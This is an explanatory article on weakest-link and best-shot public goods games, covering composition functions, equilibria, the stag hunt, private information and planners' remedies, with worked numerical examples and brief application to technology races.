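# Weakest-link coordination and its use in analysing races among several actors

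## How separate efforts combine into one result

In a weakest-link game, several participants each decide how much effort to put into a shared project, and the smallest effort determines the result for all of them. Experimental economists also call it the minimum-effort game. In its counterpart, the best-shot game, the largest effort determines the result. The economist Jack Hirshleifer introduced both in 1983 in work on public goods, which are goods such as flood protection that everyone in a group enjoys whether or not they helped to pay. Economists have since applied the two games to military alliances, work teams and computer security, and some analysts now use them to study races between developers of a dangerous technology.

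Hirshleifer illustrated the weakest-link case with an imaginary low-lying island called Anarchia, where each citizen owns a piece of the coast and decides privately how good a dyke to build there. In the version retold in *Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game* (Cartwright, Gillet and Van Vugt, 2013), the whole island floods if the weakest dyke breaks, so neither the total nor the average amount of building matters. An owner gains nothing by building higher than the lowest dyke on the island. Hirshleifer, who had been writing about disasters since the 1960s, used the island to explain why people so often behave unselfishly in them. When survival may depend on each person doing his duty, everyone is in the position of a dyke owner.

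Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* collects several examples that later writers added. A convoy crosses the ocean at the speed of its slowest ship, one poor player spoils an orchestral performance, and if each villager supplies one link of a chain bridge, the bridge holds only as much as its weakest link.

In Hirshleifer's best-shot case, there is a single prize of overwhelming importance to the community, and any one person's effort may secure it. Defence against asteroids is an example. One successful interception protects everybody on Earth, as Econ Focus' *Asteroid Defense and Types of Public Goods* (2015) points out, and a second spacecraft that would also have hit the target adds nothing. Cuts in greenhouse gas emissions follow the ordinary rule that contributions add up, so a tonne avoided counts the same whichever country avoids it.

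Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates all three rules with a city's defences. If the builders all work on one wall, its strength can depend on the sum of their efforts. If the wall varies in height and the enemy attacks at the lowest point, the city's safety depends on the smallest effort. If there are several walls, one behind another, only the highest matters.

### The composition function

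Hirshleifer called the rule that turns separate contributions into one joint result the "social composition function", or composition function for short. Sandler (2006), who applies the idea to alliances, counter-terrorism and the spread of weapons, also uses the term "aggregator", and argues that a different aggregator can call for a very different policy. "Effort" here means whatever a participant puts in, whether work, speed, money or care.

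The table shows the joint result under each rule for three people whose efforts are 2, 5 and 9, and the result after one of them adds one unit.

| Rule | Result for 2, 5, 9 | The 2 becomes 3 | The 5 becomes 6 | The 9 becomes 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 16 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Minimum (weakest link) | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Maximum (best shot) | 9 | 9 | 9 | 10 |

If the result is the sum of everyone's efforts, it makes no difference who adds the unit. If it is the minimum, only the slowest member, at 2, can improve it, and if it is the maximum, only the person at 9 can. The person in the middle has no influence under the minimum or the maximum unless their change is large enough to move them past one of the others.

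Few real tasks follow one of the three rules exactly. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985), a short correction to the original article, described a family of cases between the sum and the minimum. In these cases, the result is a weighted sum of the contributions, with weights assigned in order from the smallest contribution to the largest. If every weight is 1, the result is the sum, and if the smallest contribution has weight 1 and the rest have weight 0, it is the minimum. With weights of 1, ½ and ¼, contributions of 2, 5 and 9 give 6.75, so the smallest contribution has the most weight but the others still count.

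Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, use a formula that reaches the maximum as well. With equal weights it reads

G = (g₁^ρ + g₂^ρ + g₃^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where the g's are the three efforts, G is the joint result and ρ is a number that sets how the efforts combine. At ρ = 1 the formula is the plain sum. As ρ rises the largest effort dominates, and at ρ = 10 the efforts 2, 5 and 9 already give almost exactly 9. With ρ far below zero the smallest dominates, and at ρ = −10 the result is almost exactly 2. Economists call the intermediate cases "weaker-link" and "better-shot". A list from UN DESA (2023), the economic and social department of the United Nations, also includes threshold goods, which yield nothing until contributions pass a certain level.

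### Best replies and equilibrium

The composition function gives the joint result of the efforts people have chosen. Predicting those choices also requires knowing what effort costs them and what the result is worth to them. In Varian's model, each participant receives a value v if the joint system works, and pays c for every unit of their own effort whether the system works or not. The chance that the system works rises with the joint result, but each further unit helps less than the one before. A participant who could set the result alone would therefore stop at the level where the next unit would cost more than it was worth.

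Suppose one of two dyke owners wants a combined level of 6 and no more. His best reply is the effort that leaves him best off, given what the other owner does, and it depends on the rule for combining their efforts. Under the minimum rule, if his neighbour builds to 2, his best reply is also 2, because building higher adds no protection. If his neighbour builds to 9, his best reply is 6. Under the sum rule, his best reply is 4 if his neighbour builds to 2, and 0 if his neighbour builds to 9. Under the maximum rule, his best reply to 9 is also 0. The minimum rule is therefore the only one of the three under which a neighbour's greater effort can be a reason to do more.

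An equilibrium (in full, a Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash) is a set of choices in which no participant gains by changing only their own. Under the minimum rule, dykes of 2 and 5 are not an equilibrium, because the owner of the higher one could have saved the cost of three units and had the same protection. Dykes of 4 and 4 are an equilibrium if both owners think the fourth unit is worth its cost. Every shared height up to a limit is an equilibrium, including 2 and 2 and no dyke at all.

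An equilibrium can leave every participant worse off than another equilibrium of the same game would, in which case economists say that the better one Pareto-dominates the worse. In the laboratory version of the weakest-link game that Cartwright and colleagues use, each player picks a whole number from 1 to 7. If all pick 1, each earns 0.7, and if all pick 7, each earns 1.3. Both outcomes are equilibria, but everyone earns more in the second. However, a player who picks 7 earns only 0.1 if somebody else picks 1, which is why Cartwright and colleagues describe the higher equilibria as more exposed to strategic uncertainty, or doubt about what the others will choose.

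Participants who want different levels of protection agree that higher is better only up to a point. Suppose one owner prefers a height of 4 and the other a height of 6. Moving from 2 and 2 to 4 and 4 helps both. Beyond 4, the first owner would be paying for protection he does not think worth the money, and the second could gain only at his expense. Hirshleifer's correction concerns this range between 4 and 6. The highest equilibrium is 4, where the less demanding owner stops, but the efficient height for the two together is somewhere within the range. Even perfect coordination on the best equilibrium can therefore leave a group with less protection than is efficient, unless the keener owner finds a way to compensate the other.

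The large number of equilibria also depends on the minimum rule holding exactly. Cornes and Hartley prove, under fairly ordinary assumptions about preferences, that the game has just one equilibrium when ρ in their formula is any number below 1 other than zero. It therefore matters how closely a real task follows the minimum rule, which is an empirical question. The convoy probably fits the rule better than the orchestra, because an audience may still enjoy a concert with one weak violinist.

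### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt illustrate two different reasons why a group might fail to get what all its members want. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet when both defect they end up worse off than if both had cooperated. The stag hunt is named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. A hunter wants to stay at his post if he expects the other to stay, and leaves for the hare only if he doubts the other will.

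A weakest-link game with two players and two choices can be a stag hunt. Brooks reproduces the simplest version, from a 1998 textbook that Hirshleifer wrote with David Hirshleifer: contributing costs 1, and each player receives a benefit of 2 if both contribute and nothing otherwise. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma if the contributions add up instead, so that each one gives both players a benefit of 1, and contributing costs 1.5. A player then gains 0.5 if both contribute, gains 1 if only the other contributes, loses 0.5 by contributing alone, and gets nothing if neither contributes.

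| | Both contribute | Only this player contributes | Only the other contributes | Neither contributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum rule, cost 1 (stag hunt) | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum rule, cost 1.5 (prisoner's dilemma) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |

In the second row, if the other player contributes, a player earns 1 by holding back and 0.5 by contributing. If the other holds back, the player earns 0 by holding back and −0.5 by contributing. Holding back is better in both cases, so the only equilibrium is for neither to contribute. In the first row, a player who holds back while the other contributes earns nothing, because a lone contribution produces no benefit. There are two equilibria in which neither player randomises: both contribute, or neither does. Both players are better off in the first.

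The difference in cost does not explain the difference between the two rows. With a cost of 1.5 under the minimum rule, joint contribution would still earn each player 0.5 and a lone defector would still earn 0. The higher cost does mean that a player needs more confidence that the other will contribute. At a cost of 1, contributing is the better choice if the probability that the other player contributes is above one half; at a cost of 1.5, it must be above three quarters.

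Hirshleifer was optimistic about the first row. The 1998 textbook calls it "sensible" for each player to contribute, since the players' choices match in every equilibrium and they may as well match on the good one. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, likewise expected free riding (enjoying the good without contributing to it) to be least under the minimum rule and greatest under the maximum. The first half of that expectation follows from the payoffs, because nobody can rely on a neighbour's dyke if his own is low. The dykes may still be low, however. As Brooks points out, nothing guarantees that two people who choose independently will both contribute.

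Players in a prisoner's dilemma need something that changes their payoffs, such as a fine for defecting, because a promise that the other will cooperate only makes defection more attractive. In a stag hunt, a believable promise may be enough, provided every participant thinks the high result is worth the contribution it requires. Brooks also works through a case in which one of the two owners does not think any dyke is worth the cost. That owner builds nothing, and the other builds nothing either because a dyke on half the coast is useless. The island goes unprotected although one owner would gladly have paid for his share, and reassurance would not have changed this.

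### Conjunctive tasks

Psychologists arrived at the same distinction independently. In a 1972 classification of group tasks, Ivan Steiner called a task conjunctive if the group finishes only when every member has finished, so that the least capable member determines the group's performance. Steiner also distinguished tasks that every member must do in full, such as climbing a mountain on one rope, from tasks that a group can divide. A group can give its weakest member the easiest part of a divisible task, and so perform better than that member's ability would suggest.

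Steiner's weakest member is the one who can do least, whereas Hirshleifer's is the one who chooses to do least, perhaps because of what that member expects from the others. In 1926 Otto Köhler found that less able members of a group tried harder when their performance held the others back than when they worked alone. Later research has confirmed the effect, which is stronger when members can see how well the others are doing. Payoffs like those in the table don't include a member's wish to avoid letting the group down.

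### From dykes to races

Brooks's more basic objection to Anarchia is that an owner who wants more protection than the neighbours can build a dyke around his own land. On a square island split between two owners, each has two side-lengths of coast to defend, and walling in a whole property takes three. An owner can therefore stop depending on the other by building half as much dyke again. If both want protection, they would still save by cooperating, since separate defences need five side-lengths of dyke in total and a joint one needs four. Brooks accepts that a single dyke around the whole island still obeys the minimum rule, but the objection means that the rule binds only those who cannot protect themselves separately or who find it too expensive.

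The same caution applies to races, where speed and care are both efforts and may combine by different rules. A patent race ends when the fastest inventor finishes, while a convoy has not crossed until its slowest ship is in port. A reckless inventor may burn down only his own workshop, but if he is working with something that can spread, his neighbours depend on his care as they would on his stretch of a dyke, and a more careful rival cannot make up for the lack of it. Before applying either game to a race, an analyst therefore has to ask whether the race ends when the first competitor finishes or when the last one does, and whether one competitor's carelessness harms only that competitor or everyone.

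## Why the slowest member sets the pace

Nobody in a weakest-link game gains by working harder than the slowest member, and a short formula is enough to prove it. Each member of a group chooses an effort and receives

payoff = a × (smallest effort in the group) − c × (own effort).

Here *a* is what each member gains from one more unit of the joint result, and *c* is the cost of one unit of effort. Because *a* is greater than *c*, each member gains by supplying a unit of effort if everybody else does too. Crawford's *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (1991) relates the two numbers to the stag hunt, in which *a* reflects what a hunter can expect from the stag and *c* reflects the rabbits he could have caught in the same time.

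The laboratory game with efforts from 1 to 7 has this form, with a = 0.2, c = 0.1 and a further 0.6 that every player receives whatever happens.

### The equilibrium proof

Suppose every member chooses 5, and one of them considers a change. If he goes up to 6, the smallest effort is still 5, so he loses c and gains nothing. If he goes down to 4, he saves c but loses a, because the smallest effort falls to 4. Since a is greater than c, he ends up worse off by a − c. Larger moves multiply the loss, to c × d for going up by d units and (a − c) × d for going down by d units. He can't gain by changing his effort, so 5 by everyone is an equilibrium. The same argument holds for any common effort and any group size.

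Now suppose the efforts are unequal. At least one member must then be above the smallest effort. That member can reduce its effort to the smallest without lowering the group's minimum, and saves c for every unit it cuts. Since it gains by changing alone, no unequal set of efforts is an equilibrium.

The proof covers pure choices, in which each member settles on one effort. The game also has equilibria in which members randomise, for example by tossing a coin between 1 and 7. These are less firm than the equilibria in which everyone chooses the same effort, because members who randomise would do just as well by picking any one of the efforts they randomise between, whereas a member who departs from a common effort ends up worse off.

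If the cost c were greater than a, a member would gain by reducing their effort from any common level, so the only equilibrium would be for everyone to choose the lowest effort available. If effort were free, a member above the minimum would save nothing by doing less. Crawford notes that any combination in which at least two members share the minimum would then be an equilibrium. For example, efforts of 2, 2 and 7 would be an equilibrium because neither of the two slowest members could raise the minimum alone.

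### Effort that changes nothing

A company has three teams, each building one part of a product at the same time. The parts take 4, 6 and 9 months, and the company cannot sell the product until all three are finished. Effort here means speed, so the slowest team makes the smallest effort, and the product goes on sale after 9 months. Sales begin a month earlier if the nine-month team finishes in 8 months, but the date stays the same if the six-month team works overtime and finishes in 5. Only the nine-month team can bring the date forward, until its time is down to 6 months and the six-month team has to speed up as well.

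Suppose each team gains £20,000 for every month the launch comes forward and spends £10,000 for every month it cuts from its own schedule. If all three could have taken 9 months, the four-month team has spent £50,000 on speed and the six-month team £30,000, without bringing the launch forward. If they had known about the nine-month team, they would have taken 9 months too. Once all three do so, no team gains by speeding up alone. Yet each would be £50,000 better off if all three finished in 4 months.

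Finishing early is wasteful only if the team gave something up to work faster. If the four-month part is a smaller job and its team works at an ordinary pace, the team has lost nothing and just has to wait.

### Members who want different levels

When all members have the same a and c, they agree that a higher common effort is better. Crawford describes such games as free of the usual incentive problems, because the best outcome for everyone is already an equilibrium. Members stop agreeing when some care more about the result than others.

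Let each member's payoff be

b × (smallest effort in the group) − ½ × (own effort)²,

where b is that member's stake in the result. Effort now becomes more expensive as a member does more of it: the first unit costs ½, the second 1½ and the third 2½. Suppose three members have stakes of 2, 4 and 6.

A member's ideal effort is the level that would give him the highest payoff if everybody matched it. The member with a stake of 4 would receive 8 at a common effort of 4 and 7.5 at a common effort of 3 or 5, so his ideal is 4. With this formula the ideal always equals the stake, b, because a small increase in common effort adds to a member's payoff at a rate of b and reduces it at a rate equal to the current effort, so the increase helps him only while effort is below b. The three ideals are therefore 2, 4 and 6.

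| Common effort | Stake 2 | Stake 4 | Stake 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 18 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 13.5 | 22.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| 5 | −2.5 | 7.5 | 17.5 | 22.5 |
| 6 | −6 | 6 | 18 | 18 |

A common effort of 3 is not an equilibrium, because the member with a stake of 2 receives 1.5 and can get 2 by dropping to an effort of 2. The others will then drop to 2 as well, since their third unit of effort no longer adds anything. The highest equilibrium is a common effort of 2. More generally, Cornes and Hartley prove that, under ordinary assumptions about preferences, the equilibria are exactly the common efforts from zero up to the lowest ideal effort in the group.

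The total payoff, however, is greatest at 4, where it is 24, compared with 18 at 2. Moving from 2 to 4 lowers the slowest member's payoff by 2 and raises the other two members' payoffs by 2 and 6. They could pay him to move and still be better off. Without such a payment, he has no reason to move.

An agreement to cooperate does not solve this by itself. *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology* (Caparrós and Finus, 2016) studies groups in which some members sign an agreement to maximise their combined payoff and the rest act alone. If the members with stakes of 4 and 6 sign, their best joint effort is 5, but the result stays at 2 because the third member still chooses 2. If the members with stakes of 2 and 4 sign, the best level for the pair is 3. The slowest member then receives 1.5 inside the agreement but would receive 2 by leaving it. Any agreement that raises the result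 has to include the slowest member, and Caparrós and Finus prove that he does better outside it whenever members have different ideals and cannot pay one another.

Varian obtains a similar gap when members value the result equally but have different costs. The best level for the group depends on the members' average cost, while the highest equilibrium depends on the highest cost among them. The gap is likely to be wider in a larger group. If costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average stays near one half at any group size, but the highest cost is typically about two thirds in a group of two and nine tenths in a group of nine.

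### The ceiling and the level a group reaches

The slowest member's ideal is the upper limit on the group's common effort, but the group may settle lower. For the three members in the table, a common effort of 1 is also an equilibrium, even though all of them would prefer 2. If each expects the others to stop at 1, stopping at 1 is the best reply. How far below the limit the group settles depends on what the members believe about one another.

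At an effort of 1, the group's total payoff is 10.5, which is 13.5 below what it could be. The members' beliefs account for 7.5 of that shortfall, because they could all move up to 2 without anyone losing. The other 6 comes from the slowest member's ceiling of 2. Reassurance could recover at most the 7.5, because the slowest member prefers 2 even when certain that the others will choose 4. Raising his stake from 2 to 4 would raise the ceiling to 4, but an effort of 1 would remain an equilibrium.

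Much of the theory ignores the role of beliefs by assuming that a group will reach its best equilibrium. Caparrós and Finus make this assumption when they conclude that identical members need no agreement. The conclusion is correct about the best outcome the group can achieve, since identical members have the same ideal and nobody holds the others below it, but it is less reliable as a prediction of what the group will do. *Institution formation in weakest-link games* (Caparrós, Blanco and Finus, 2025) reports an experiment in which players could form an institution. Several standard theories predicted the best equilibrium as the only outcome, but the groups did not reach it. Only a model with bounded rationality, in which players sometimes make mistakes and allow for the mistakes of others, could explain their behaviour.

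### Hirshleifer's claim about underprovision

Hirshleifer argued in his original article that groups fall short of the efficient level by less under the minimum rule than under the sum rule. The reason is clearest with three identical members, each with a stake of 4 and the same rising cost of effort as before.

Under the sum rule, a member who adds a unit gains 4 himself and ignores the 8 that goes to the other two. He stops at an effort of 4, where the burden of another unit would outweigh the 4 he gains from it. The group would do best if each member went on to 12. Under the minimum rule, raising the result by one unit requires another unit from every member, so all three share the effort as well as the benefit. The best level for the group is then 4 each, which is also the level each member wants.

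Group size matters under the sum rule for the same reason. With thirty such members, the efficient effort would be 120 each, but each would still stop at 4. Under the minimum rule, the efficient effort and the effort at which each member stops both remain 4. Varian proves that, under the minimum rule, any number of identical members can reach the efficient level in equilibrium.

The claim weakens as members' stakes become less equal. With stakes of 2, 4 and 6, the highest equilibrium under the minimum rule is half the efficient level. Under the sum rule, the same three people would contribute 2, 4 and 6, for a total of 12, which is a third of the efficient total of 36. The minimum rule still does better, though by much less. With stakes of 0, 4 and 8, the minimum rule produces nothing, while the sum rule still produces a third of the efficient amount. For three members with these payoffs,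 the minimum rule does worse than the sum rule when the lowest stake is below a third of the average.

Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that groups are more likely to provide a common good if one member has a large enough interest in it to provide it alone. That works if the large member's effort can replace everyone else's. *Inequality and Inefficiency in Joint Projects* (Ray, Baland and Dagnelie, 2007) examines how replaceable efforts must be for Olson's argument to hold. It measures this by the elasticity of substitution, which is zero under the minimum rule and infinite under the sum rule. It finds that at an elasticity of two or less, every step towards equal shares of the output raises the total payoff, which is largest when the shares are equal. This covers every value of ρ up to one half in the previous section's formula, so the result applies well beyond the strict minimum. At the strict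 minimum, if the three members in the table divided their combined stake of 12 into 4, 4 and 4, their highest equilibrium would be 4 and their total payoff 24.

### Rules close to the minimum

If three members make efforts of 2, 5 and 9 under a weaker-link rule with ρ at −1, one more unit from the slowest member raises the joint result by about 26 per cent. The same unit raises it by about 4 per cent if it comes from the member at 5, and by about 1 per cent if it comes from the member at 9. Many real cases are probably of this kind. *Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) lists disease control, peacekeeping and the control of computer viruses among the international problems that follow weaker-link or better-shot rules.

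Such a rule has a single equilibrium, so it might seem to remove the problem of beliefs. Cornes and Hartley asked whether it would also show which of the many weakest-link equilibria is the natural one. They found that, with identical members, the single equilibrium does not approach the best weakest-link equilibrium as ρ becomes increasingly negative and the rule approaches the minimum.

In their example, each member divides an income, say 12, between himself and the joint project, and his payoff can be the amount he keeps multiplied by the joint result. Under the exact minimum rule, the highest equilibrium is a contribution of 6 each. As the softer rule approaches the minimum, its equilibrium approaches 4 each in a group of two, 3 in a group of three and 1 in a group of eleven.

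The difference comes from the effect of a small change by one member. Under the exact minimum rule, a member at the common effort gains nothing by raising his effort slightly but suffers the full loss if he lowers it, and the threat of that loss keeps him from doing so. Under a smooth rule, a small change has about the same effect in both directions. When the rule is very close to the minimum and n members make equal efforts, that effect is about 1/n of the change. Each member therefore bears the whole burden of any extra effort but raises the group's result by only about 1/n of that effort, so he settles on less effort in a larger group.

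Varian's conclusion that group size makes no difference to identical members is therefore fragile. It holds for the exact minimum rule but, at least in Cornes and Hartley's model, fails for rules arbitrarily close to it. Real members may not respond to such small differences, particularly if they have only a few levels of effort to choose from. Still, an analyst may expect too much of a group if they treat its project as weakest-link because the slowest member matters most, and then assume that the group will reach its best equilibrium.

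### Costs that only their owner knows

In all of these examples, the members know what the others want. Barbieri and Malueg (2011), in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, drop that assumption. Their example is two countries trying to keep advanced weapons from a common enemy, who will go to the least guarded source and may then attack either of them. Each country has its own intelligence about the threat and its own alternative uses for the money. In the model, each member knows his own cost per unit of effort but only how likely the others are to have higher or lower costs.

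A member benefits from adding a unit of effort only if all the others turn out to have contributed at least as much. In one of Barbieri and Malueg's examples, the next unit of a joint result G is worth 1 − G, costs per unit lie between 0 and 1, and the probability that a member's cost is c or less is √c. In a group of two, a member with a cost of 0.25 would contribute 0.75 if he knew that the other would match him, because at that point the next unit is worth exactly what it costs. In the best equilibrium he contributes 0.5. The next unit would then be worth 0.5 if the other member also supplied it, but the probability of that is only one half, so its expected value is 0.25, which equals his cost.

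This caution lowers the result even though every member is willing to contribute up to the true ceiling. Two members with these costs achieve an average result of one third, but would average one half if they knew each other's costs. Three members contribute nothing even in the best equilibrium, but would average 0.4 with full knowledge. Contributions fall all the way to zero partly because the example allows for a member whose cost is too high for him ever to contribute. A group that could rule out such a member would do better.

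Members also respond to one another's likely costs. If one member's costs are likely to be higher than before, the other contributes less, and the first contributes less in turn. *On the voluntary provision of “weakest‐link” public goods* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2019) also shows that all members benefit when even one of them is likely to have lower costs.

They also find that making members more alike can lower their payoffs, which qualifies the case for equality. When costs are known, a narrower spread around the same average helps because it brings the slowest member closer to the rest. When costs are private, a member with low costs must judge how likely the others are to have costs as low as his. If costs tend to be either very low or very high, there is a fair chance that the others' costs are low too. If costs cluster around the middle, he can be almost sure that the others will contribute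 less than he would like, so he cuts back. Barbieri and Malueg's earlier paper has examples in which a narrower spread helps and others in which it hurts.

Talking beforehand can remove the problem, but only if members can be precise. If they can only announce "my prospects are good" or "my prospects are poor", each wants to be thought a good prospect so that the other will contribute more, so neither can believe the other. If they can state their exact costs, there is an equilibrium in which everyone tells the truth and the group reaches its ceiling. A member who exaggerated his costs would risk pulling the result below the level he himself wanted.

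### When a real project fits

The minimum rule describes a project well if three conditions hold: the parts cannot substitute for one another, nobody can do another member's part, and the group cannot go ahead without every member. Several of the standard examples fail at least one of these conditions.

A chain bridge meets the condition on substitution, but Brooks objects that early builders did not use chains. They twisted vines or ropes together, and if one rope failed, the others could carry the load. He makes the same point about military fronts, because in the First World War an enemy could overrun part of a front without the rest collapsing. The Maginot Line, however, failed much as the theory would suggest, when the German army went round it through Belgium.

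The product with three parts takes 19 team-months of work in all. If every team could work equally well on every part, the three could share the work and finish in a little over 6 months instead of 9. The amount of work done would then follow the sum rule, with its weak incentives. Caparrós and Finus leave help in kind out of their model because it largely turns a weakest-link problem into a summation problem. Teams with different skills, or countries that will not let foreign inspectors guard their weapons, have less scope for such help.

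The slowest member may not limit the group's pace if the others can go ahead without it. If the company can sell its product without the nine-month part, it can launch after six months. Even the convoy is a less clear example than it appears. Brooks notes that wartime convoys would sail on without a ship that had engine trouble. The Queen Mary was fast enough to cross most of the Atlantic without a convoy.

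## When the largest effort decides

In a best-shot game, one participant's work makes everyone else's unnecessary. Three laboratories looking for the same vaccine come close to this if the most thorough search finds it and all three countries can then use it. The payoffs for three members with stakes of 2, 4 and 6 need only one change, from the smallest effort to the largest:

payoff = b × (largest effort in the group) − ½ × (own effort)².

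As before, b is a member's stake in the result. A member working alone chooses an effort equal to b, which leaves him with ½b². If someone else already supplies an effort of y, he can do nothing and receive b × y, which is more than ½b² whenever y is above half of b. The member with a stake of 6 therefore works if the largest effort among the others is below 3, and does nothing if it is above 3. He never tops up another member's effort, because if someone else supplies 4, he would have to supply 5 himself to raise the result by one.

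No equilibrium has more than one contributor. If the contributors' efforts differ, any effort below the highest is wasted, and if they are equal, any one contributor could stop without changing the result. Everybody being idle is not an equilibrium either, since any member with a stake would gain by starting. That leaves three possible equilibria, each with a single contributor.

| Sole contributor | Result | Payoff, stake 2 | Payoff, stake 4 | Payoff, stake 6 | Total | Equilibrium? |
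|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stake 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 12 | 22 | No |
| Stake 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 24 | 40 | Yes |
| Stake 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 | 18 | 54 | Yes |

The first row does not give an equilibrium because the member with a stake of 6 would get 18 by working, which is more than the 12 he gets by relying on an effort of 2. Cornes and Hartley call a member potentially active if all the others would rather rely on his ideal effort than work themselves. They prove the general result that there is one equilibrium for each potentially active member, in which he supplies his ideal effort and nobody else contributes.

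The group would do best if one member worked to a level of 12, the sum of the three stakes, for a total payoff of 72. The better equilibrium reaches half that level, and the worse one reaches a third of it. As under the sum rule, the shortfall grows with the size of the group.

### Why the cheapest contributor may stay idle

Suppose two members both have a stake of 6, but effort costs the first ½ × (own effort)² and the second ¾ × (own effort)². Working alone, the first would choose an effort of 6 and the second 4. If the first does the work, his payoff is 18 and the second's is 36. If the second does it, the first's payoff is 24 and the second's is 12. Both outcomes are equilibria. In the second, the member with the higher cost of effort does the work, the group's result is lower, and the total payoff is 36 instead of 54. The first member could raise the total by taking over, but his payoff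 would drop from 24 to 18.

In an early version of his paper, Varian treats best shot as equivalent to total effort, his name for the sum rule, and concludes that the member with the highest ratio of benefit to cost supplies all the effort. This is correct for total effort in his model, where each unit of effort costs the same, but it may not hold for best shot. Suppose the member with the higher ratio wants a level of 8, and the other wants 6 and is already supplying 6. Under total effort, the first needs to add only 2. The second then has more than he wants and cuts back, the first fills the gap, and this continues until the first supplies all 8. Under the maximum rule, adding 2 would not change the result, so the first would have to supply 8 himself to raise it from 6 to 8, and that may not be worth the cost.

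A gift of money can change who contributes. In an example from Cornes and Hartley, two people each have an income of 8, and each one's payoff is the money he keeps multiplied by the largest contribution. Either could end up as the contributor. If the first does, he contributes 4 and his payoff is 16, while the second's is 32. If the first instead gives 4 of his income to the second beforehand, their incomes become 4 and 12, and only the second would contribute. He contributes 6, and the payoffs are 24 and 36, so both gain. But the first person would want to make the gift only if he expected to be the contributor. If he expected the second to contribute anyway, the gift would lower his payoff from 32 to 24.

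### Players who want to differ

Under the maximum rule, each player receives 2 if at least one player contributes, whereas in the stag hunt both had to contribute. Contributing still costs 1.

| | Both contribute | Only this player contributes | Only the other contributes | Neither contributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum rule | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximum rule | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

A player does best by copying the other in the first row and by doing the opposite in the second. Economists call efforts strategic complements if more effort by one participant gives the others a reason to do more, and strategic substitutes if it gives them a reason to do less. Arce and Sandler compare weaker-link goods to strategic complements and better-shot goods to strategic substitutes.

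Under the maximum rule, each player prefers the equilibrium in which the other contributes, whereas stag-hunt players agree on which equilibrium is best and need only enough confidence to choose it. A believable promise to contribute still lets the players coordinate, because the other player can then safely do nothing, but each would rather be the one to announce that he won't contribute.

If neither player can commit to a choice and nothing distinguishes them, both may choose at random. Each is indifferent between contributing and holding back when the other contributes with probability one half. If both contribute with that probability, there is a one in four chance that neither does and the same chance that both do. In a group of ten with the same payoffs, each member contributes only about 7 per cent of the time, and the chance that nobody contributes rises to 46 per cent.

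Arce and Sandler argue that countries can do better with a shared signal, which a treaty or an alliance might provide. Here the signal could be a coin toss that both players see. If the first player contributes on heads and the second on tails, exactly one always contributes, and each player's average payoff rises from 1 to 1.5. Neither has a reason to deviate if he expects the other to follow the coin.

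Under a softer, better-shot rule, the second-largest effort may still be useful. Arce and Sandler's example is polio, for which the Salk and Sabin vaccines both brought benefits. In one of their numerical games, two countries can each contribute up to two units. In one equilibrium, the first country contributes two units and the second none, with payoffs of 3 and 7. In another, the first still contributes two units but the second contributes one, and the payoffs are 5 and 7.

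However, the prediction that only one member contributes is less fragile than the weakest-link prediction. Slightly softening the minimum rule could move identical members well away from their best equilibrium. Cornes and Hartley find no such jump at the best-shot end of their formula, at least for the preferences they study. Once ρ is high enough, the equilibria are exactly those of the best-shot game, except in borderline cases where a member is indifferent between working and staying idle.

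### Whom a planner should charge or pay

Varian studies the reliability of computer systems, where a planner (a court, regulator or employer) may be able to make participants pay when a system fails. Who should pay depends on the composition function.

| Rule | Who works in equilibrium | Who should work | Whom to charge after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | The member with the highest ratio of benefit to cost | The member with the lowest cost | The member with the lowest cost |
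| Weakest link | Everyone, at a level no higher than the least keen member wants | Everyone equally | Anyone below a set standard |
| Best shot | One potentially active member | The member with the lowest cost | The member with the lowest cost |

Under total effort, the work may fall to a member who has the highest ratio of benefit to cost because he values the system highly, even though another member could do it at lower cost. Varian's remedy is to make the member with the lowest cost of effort pay for the losses that a failure causes the others. That member then weighs everyone's losses against his own cost of effort, as a planner would want.

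If the money goes to the victims, they lose their reason to prevent a failure, because they receive the full value of the system whether it works or not. In Varian's model, this does no harm under total effort, since the victims should not be working anyway. It helps under the maximum rule, because the other members won't do the work once they are sure of compensation, so the member who can do it at the lowest cost can't leave it to them.

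Under the minimum rule, the same compensation would be a mistake, because the system needs the victims' effort too. Varian therefore recommends a negligence rule. The court sets a standard of care at the efficient level, and a member pays for the others' losses only if he fell short of it. A member who expects the others to meet the standard prefers to meet it too, even if he would otherwise have chosen a lower level. Other equilibria remain, but the published standard gives everyone the same level to aim for.

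The effect of a subsidy also depends on who receives it. In the example of two members with stakes of 6, suppose a planner pays one member 6 for every unit of the joint result, so that this member acts on the combined stake of 12. If the lower-cost member receives the subsidy, he works to 12 and the total payoff is 72, not counting the subsidy as a gain. If the higher-cost member receives it, he stops at 8 and the total is 48, which is less than the 54 the group would get if the lower-cost member did the work without a subsidy.

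Varian points out that a larger group tends to make a system more reliable under total effort and less reliable under weakest link. If members are drawn at random and their costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the lowest cost is typically about one third in a group of two and one tenth in a group of nine. A wider search therefore helps a planner who needs only one good contributor, but each recruit adds risk when everybody must contribute.

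### Best-shot games in the laboratory

Harrison and Hirshleifer wanted to explain why people free-ride far less than the standard theory predicts. One possibility was that the theory assumes the sum rule while many real tasks follow another. They tested all three rules under a sequential protocol, in which players moved one after the other, and a sealed-bid protocol, in which they chose simultaneously. The results of sequential play strongly confirmed the predictions for all three rules. With sealed bids, the players made only partial progress towards the theoretical ideal.

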